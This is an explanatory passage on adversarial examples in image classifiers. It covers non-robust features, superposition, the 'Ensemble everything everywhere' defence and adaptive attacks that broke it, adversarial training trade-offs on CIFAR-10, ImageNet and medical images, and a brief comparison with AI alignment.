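Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs contain many cues like the weak ones in this model. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is positive. A useful feature is *non-robust* if a small deliberate change to the input can make that correlation negative. In the example, a shift of 0.2 lowers E[y·f(x)] from 0.1 to −0.1 for a weak cue and from 0.9 to 0.7 for the strong cue.

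Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the altered set looks like normal photographs with random labels. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original set and 10% for guessing.

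In a stricter version, every image of a class got the same wrong label. For example, every cat was altered towards "deer" and labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible animal would call an ordinary cat a deer. The network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have relied heavily on non-robust features even though robust ones also predicted its training labels.

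Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations had added faint traces of robust features to the random-label images. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on those images, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the stricter version. There was therefore no sign that leakage explained the 43.7%.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a broader objection by constructing alterations that fooled one network but not others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52% for ordinary attacks. In a repeat of the stricter experiment, a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, reaching 2.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary attacks. Some adversarial examples therefore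 exploit quirks of a particular network instead of cues in the data.

In Nakkiran's second example, a network failed to be robust even though it had many strong, redundant cues. Each image was all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. Any one of the 1,024 pixels was enough to give the answer, and a simple classifier could have withstood a change of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it had memorised 10,000 of these images, including the wrong labels, changed its answer for almost every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but fitting the wrong labels made its rule needlessly complicated.

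Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features explain every adversarial example, and that fixing the quirks would still leave the examples that those features do explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common each kind is by checking whether alterations that fooled one network also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. When each pixel could change by at most 3 out of 255 brightness levels, about 40% of successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. At 8 out of 255, that share fell to 0.2%. This suggests that averaging such networks would help mainly against weak attacks, because stronger ones work through features that all the networks share.

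Researchers also disagree about what the shared features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tried to learn from these non-robust features with four training methods, three of which use no labels. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, training on non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy of training on normal images, compared with 79% for robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may have put the label-free methods at a disadvantage. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, they are ordinary cues to the object, and a small change can alter them simply because they are small.

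### Features that overlap inside the network

A newer explanation for why such attacks work is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Few features are active in a normal image, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 900 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with the direction for "truck". Activating each of them by 0.02 adds 900 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.9, to the evidence for a truck, almost as much as fully activating the truck feature. As with the 900 weak cues, the small effects add up because they all shift the prediction in the same direction.

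Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks whose features they knew. The attacks they found by search pointed in nearly the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. As the arrangement of features in two networks became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which also tested a standard image network, likewise calls superposition at least one cause.

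### A defence built from many views

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to use redundancy as a defence, starting from an analogy with human vision. Our eyes are always moving and see sharply only at the centre, so we recognise an object from many shifted and blurred views instead of one still picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made copies of each image at four resolutions, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, added random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour, and gave all the copies together to a single network.

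They also took predictions from the network's intermediate layers. When an attack made the final layer label a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly indicated a dog. They combined the layers' predictions using CrossMax, which rescales the scores so that no layer or class dominates. For each class, it then takes the median score, or one a few places from the top, instead of the mean, so a single layer with badly wrong scores has little influence.

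The standard test allows each pixel to change by up to 8 out of 255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. These scores were comparable to or better than the best published ones, and the method did not use attacked images for training.

The weak point was the evidence that the layers fail separately. The intermediate layers had withstood attacks aimed at the final layer, but an attacker who knows that all the layers count can target them all.

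In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code, then designed attacks specifically for it. On CIFAR-10, the released code produces a somewhat less robust model than the best one in the original paper.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| Standard set of attacks | 62% | 48% |
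| Attacks adapted to the defence | 11% | 14% |

The standard attacks search for harmful changes to an image by measuring how the output responds to tiny ones. The defence's random noise and CrossMax made this response so erratic that the search stalled, even though harmful changes were close by. Zhang and colleagues got around this by attacking a simpler version of the defence and averaging out the noise. They also showed that a routine check would have revealed the problem. When they ran the original attacks on a model built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, the attacks found one only 60% of the time.

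The fall from 62% to 11% was measured on only 100 test images, which is too few for precise figures but enough to establish a large drop. An ordinary network scores about 1% in such tests, so the defence retains a little robustness. Yeo and colleagues' ensemble has faced only one fairly short attack, and that attack may have stalled in the same way.

The first version of the re-evaluation mistakenly allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort discovered the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The critics still consider the multi-resolution idea useful for interpreting networks, generating images and constructing attacks that transfer to other models. Attacks on the defended model also look meaningful to people, with visible traces of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had hypothesised that a model with this property would be robust, but the re-evaluation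 provides a clear counterexample.

### Fort's comparison with AI alignment

Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial examples as a mismatch between human and machine vision. The two agree on most images, including noisy ones, but an attacker can search for the exceptions, which tests on a fixed set of images will miss. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for AI alignment, which means making powerful AI systems act as people intend. They warn that getting the desired behaviour for every possible text and image may be even harder.

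The comparison is convincing about testing, since Fort's own defence passed standard attacks and then failed adapted ones. It is less helpful for finding solutions, because an attack on an image classifier has a precise size limit and a known right answer, while people's intentions are often unclear.

Salvatore and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently classifies as cats vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of cats vary along only about 10 to 20. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog must lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but this correlation does not show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

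### Small changes also bias people

These attacks also have some effect on people. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), people saw two images and chose the one that looked more like a cat. Neither was a cat, but one had been subtly changed so that computer vision models classified it as a cat, and the other so that they classified it as a truck. With changes of size 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, people's choices were biased by about 2% to 3% towards the image that models classified as a cat. Larger changes had a larger effect.

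If this means that people chose the "cat" image about 52.5% of the time, a researcher would need around 1,500 choices to reliably distinguish the effect from guessing. By contrast, changes of at most 3 made Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network wrong on 96% of CIFAR-10 images. The tasks are very different, though, because a person who leans towards one image in a forced choice has not mistaken it for a cat.

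The experiment suggests that people are slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks. It does not show how far the best possible attack could bias people, because the attackers optimised these changes against computer models. They could not calculate how a person's visual system would respond to each pixel, as they could for a network.

### Training that gives up weak cues

Adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile cues because, at each update, it makes the most harmful allowed change it can find to an image and trains the model to still predict the correct label.

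The model with 900 weak cues shows why this works. A weak cue with a positive weight w contributes wη to the right answer on average, but only w(η − ε) when the attacker can shift it by ε. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the contribution under attack is negative, so the best weight is zero. If ε were 0.05, the cue would still help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak cues are about a third stronger than in this example, a standard linear classifier is over 99% accurate in familiar conditions and under 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training makes it 95% accurate in both cases, which is the accuracy of the strong cue alone.

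They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while adversarial training ignored those below a certain strength. Ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to compress 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings tested, including two in which ordinary training dropped none. But the weak features had a thirtieth of the strong ones' amplitude, so dropping a weak feature added about 1/900 as much squared error as dropping a strong one. Adversarial training could be less likely to drop weak cues that contribute more to the task.

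The protection is substantial against attacks about as large as those used in training, but it does not extend to much larger ones. The table shows Crawford and colleagues' 2026 results for CIFAR-10.

| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

These figures come from a single attack method, so a stronger attack might lower them. They are also not a record, since Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparisons imply that the best published score at 8/255 in 2024 was about 73%. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still judged that networks were nowhere near as robust as human vision.

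Giving up weak cues makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network classified 76.2% of them correctly. The attack sizes in the table are limits on the total change to an image.

| Attack size in training | Accuracy on normal photographs | Only the ordinary network right | Only the adversarially trained network right |
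|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 16.9% | 3.6% |

The last column suggests that weak cues sometimes mislead a network even on unaltered images. In the comparison with attack size 1, removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on up to 32% of these photographs. However, any two networks will disagree about some images, so part of the 4% may be due to chance. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group, but others replaced them and the total hardly changed.

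The same trade-off can favour adversarial training when images are corrupted. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested adversarial training on five kinds of medical image. It raised accuracy under noise, blur and other corruptions on all of them except chest images for detecting pneumonia. On tissue slides, accuracy fell from 89% to 76% in familiar conditions but rose from 25% to 46% under corruption. On retinal scans, it fell from 83% to 73% and rose from 28% to 61%. Under attacks of up to 4/255, the adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74%, while the ordinary ones scored almost zero.

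These corruptions were artificial and did not change the relation between an object and its surroundings. When that relation changed in Moayeri and colleagues' tests, adversarially trained networks did worse than expected.

Another approach is to add a cue that the attacker cannot easily change. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, classified road signs first by their shape, measured with lidar, and then used the camera to choose among signs of that shape. An altered camera image could make an ordinary classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, but the lidar still measured an octagon, which ruled out the round speed-limit sign. They report gains in both accuracy and robustness. The method works because it excludes signs of the wrong shape whatever the camera shows, whereas if the cues were added together,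 the camera could outweigh the shape. It also depends on the attacker being unable to tamper with the lidar, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that it is too strong to assume an attacker has no access to an added feature.
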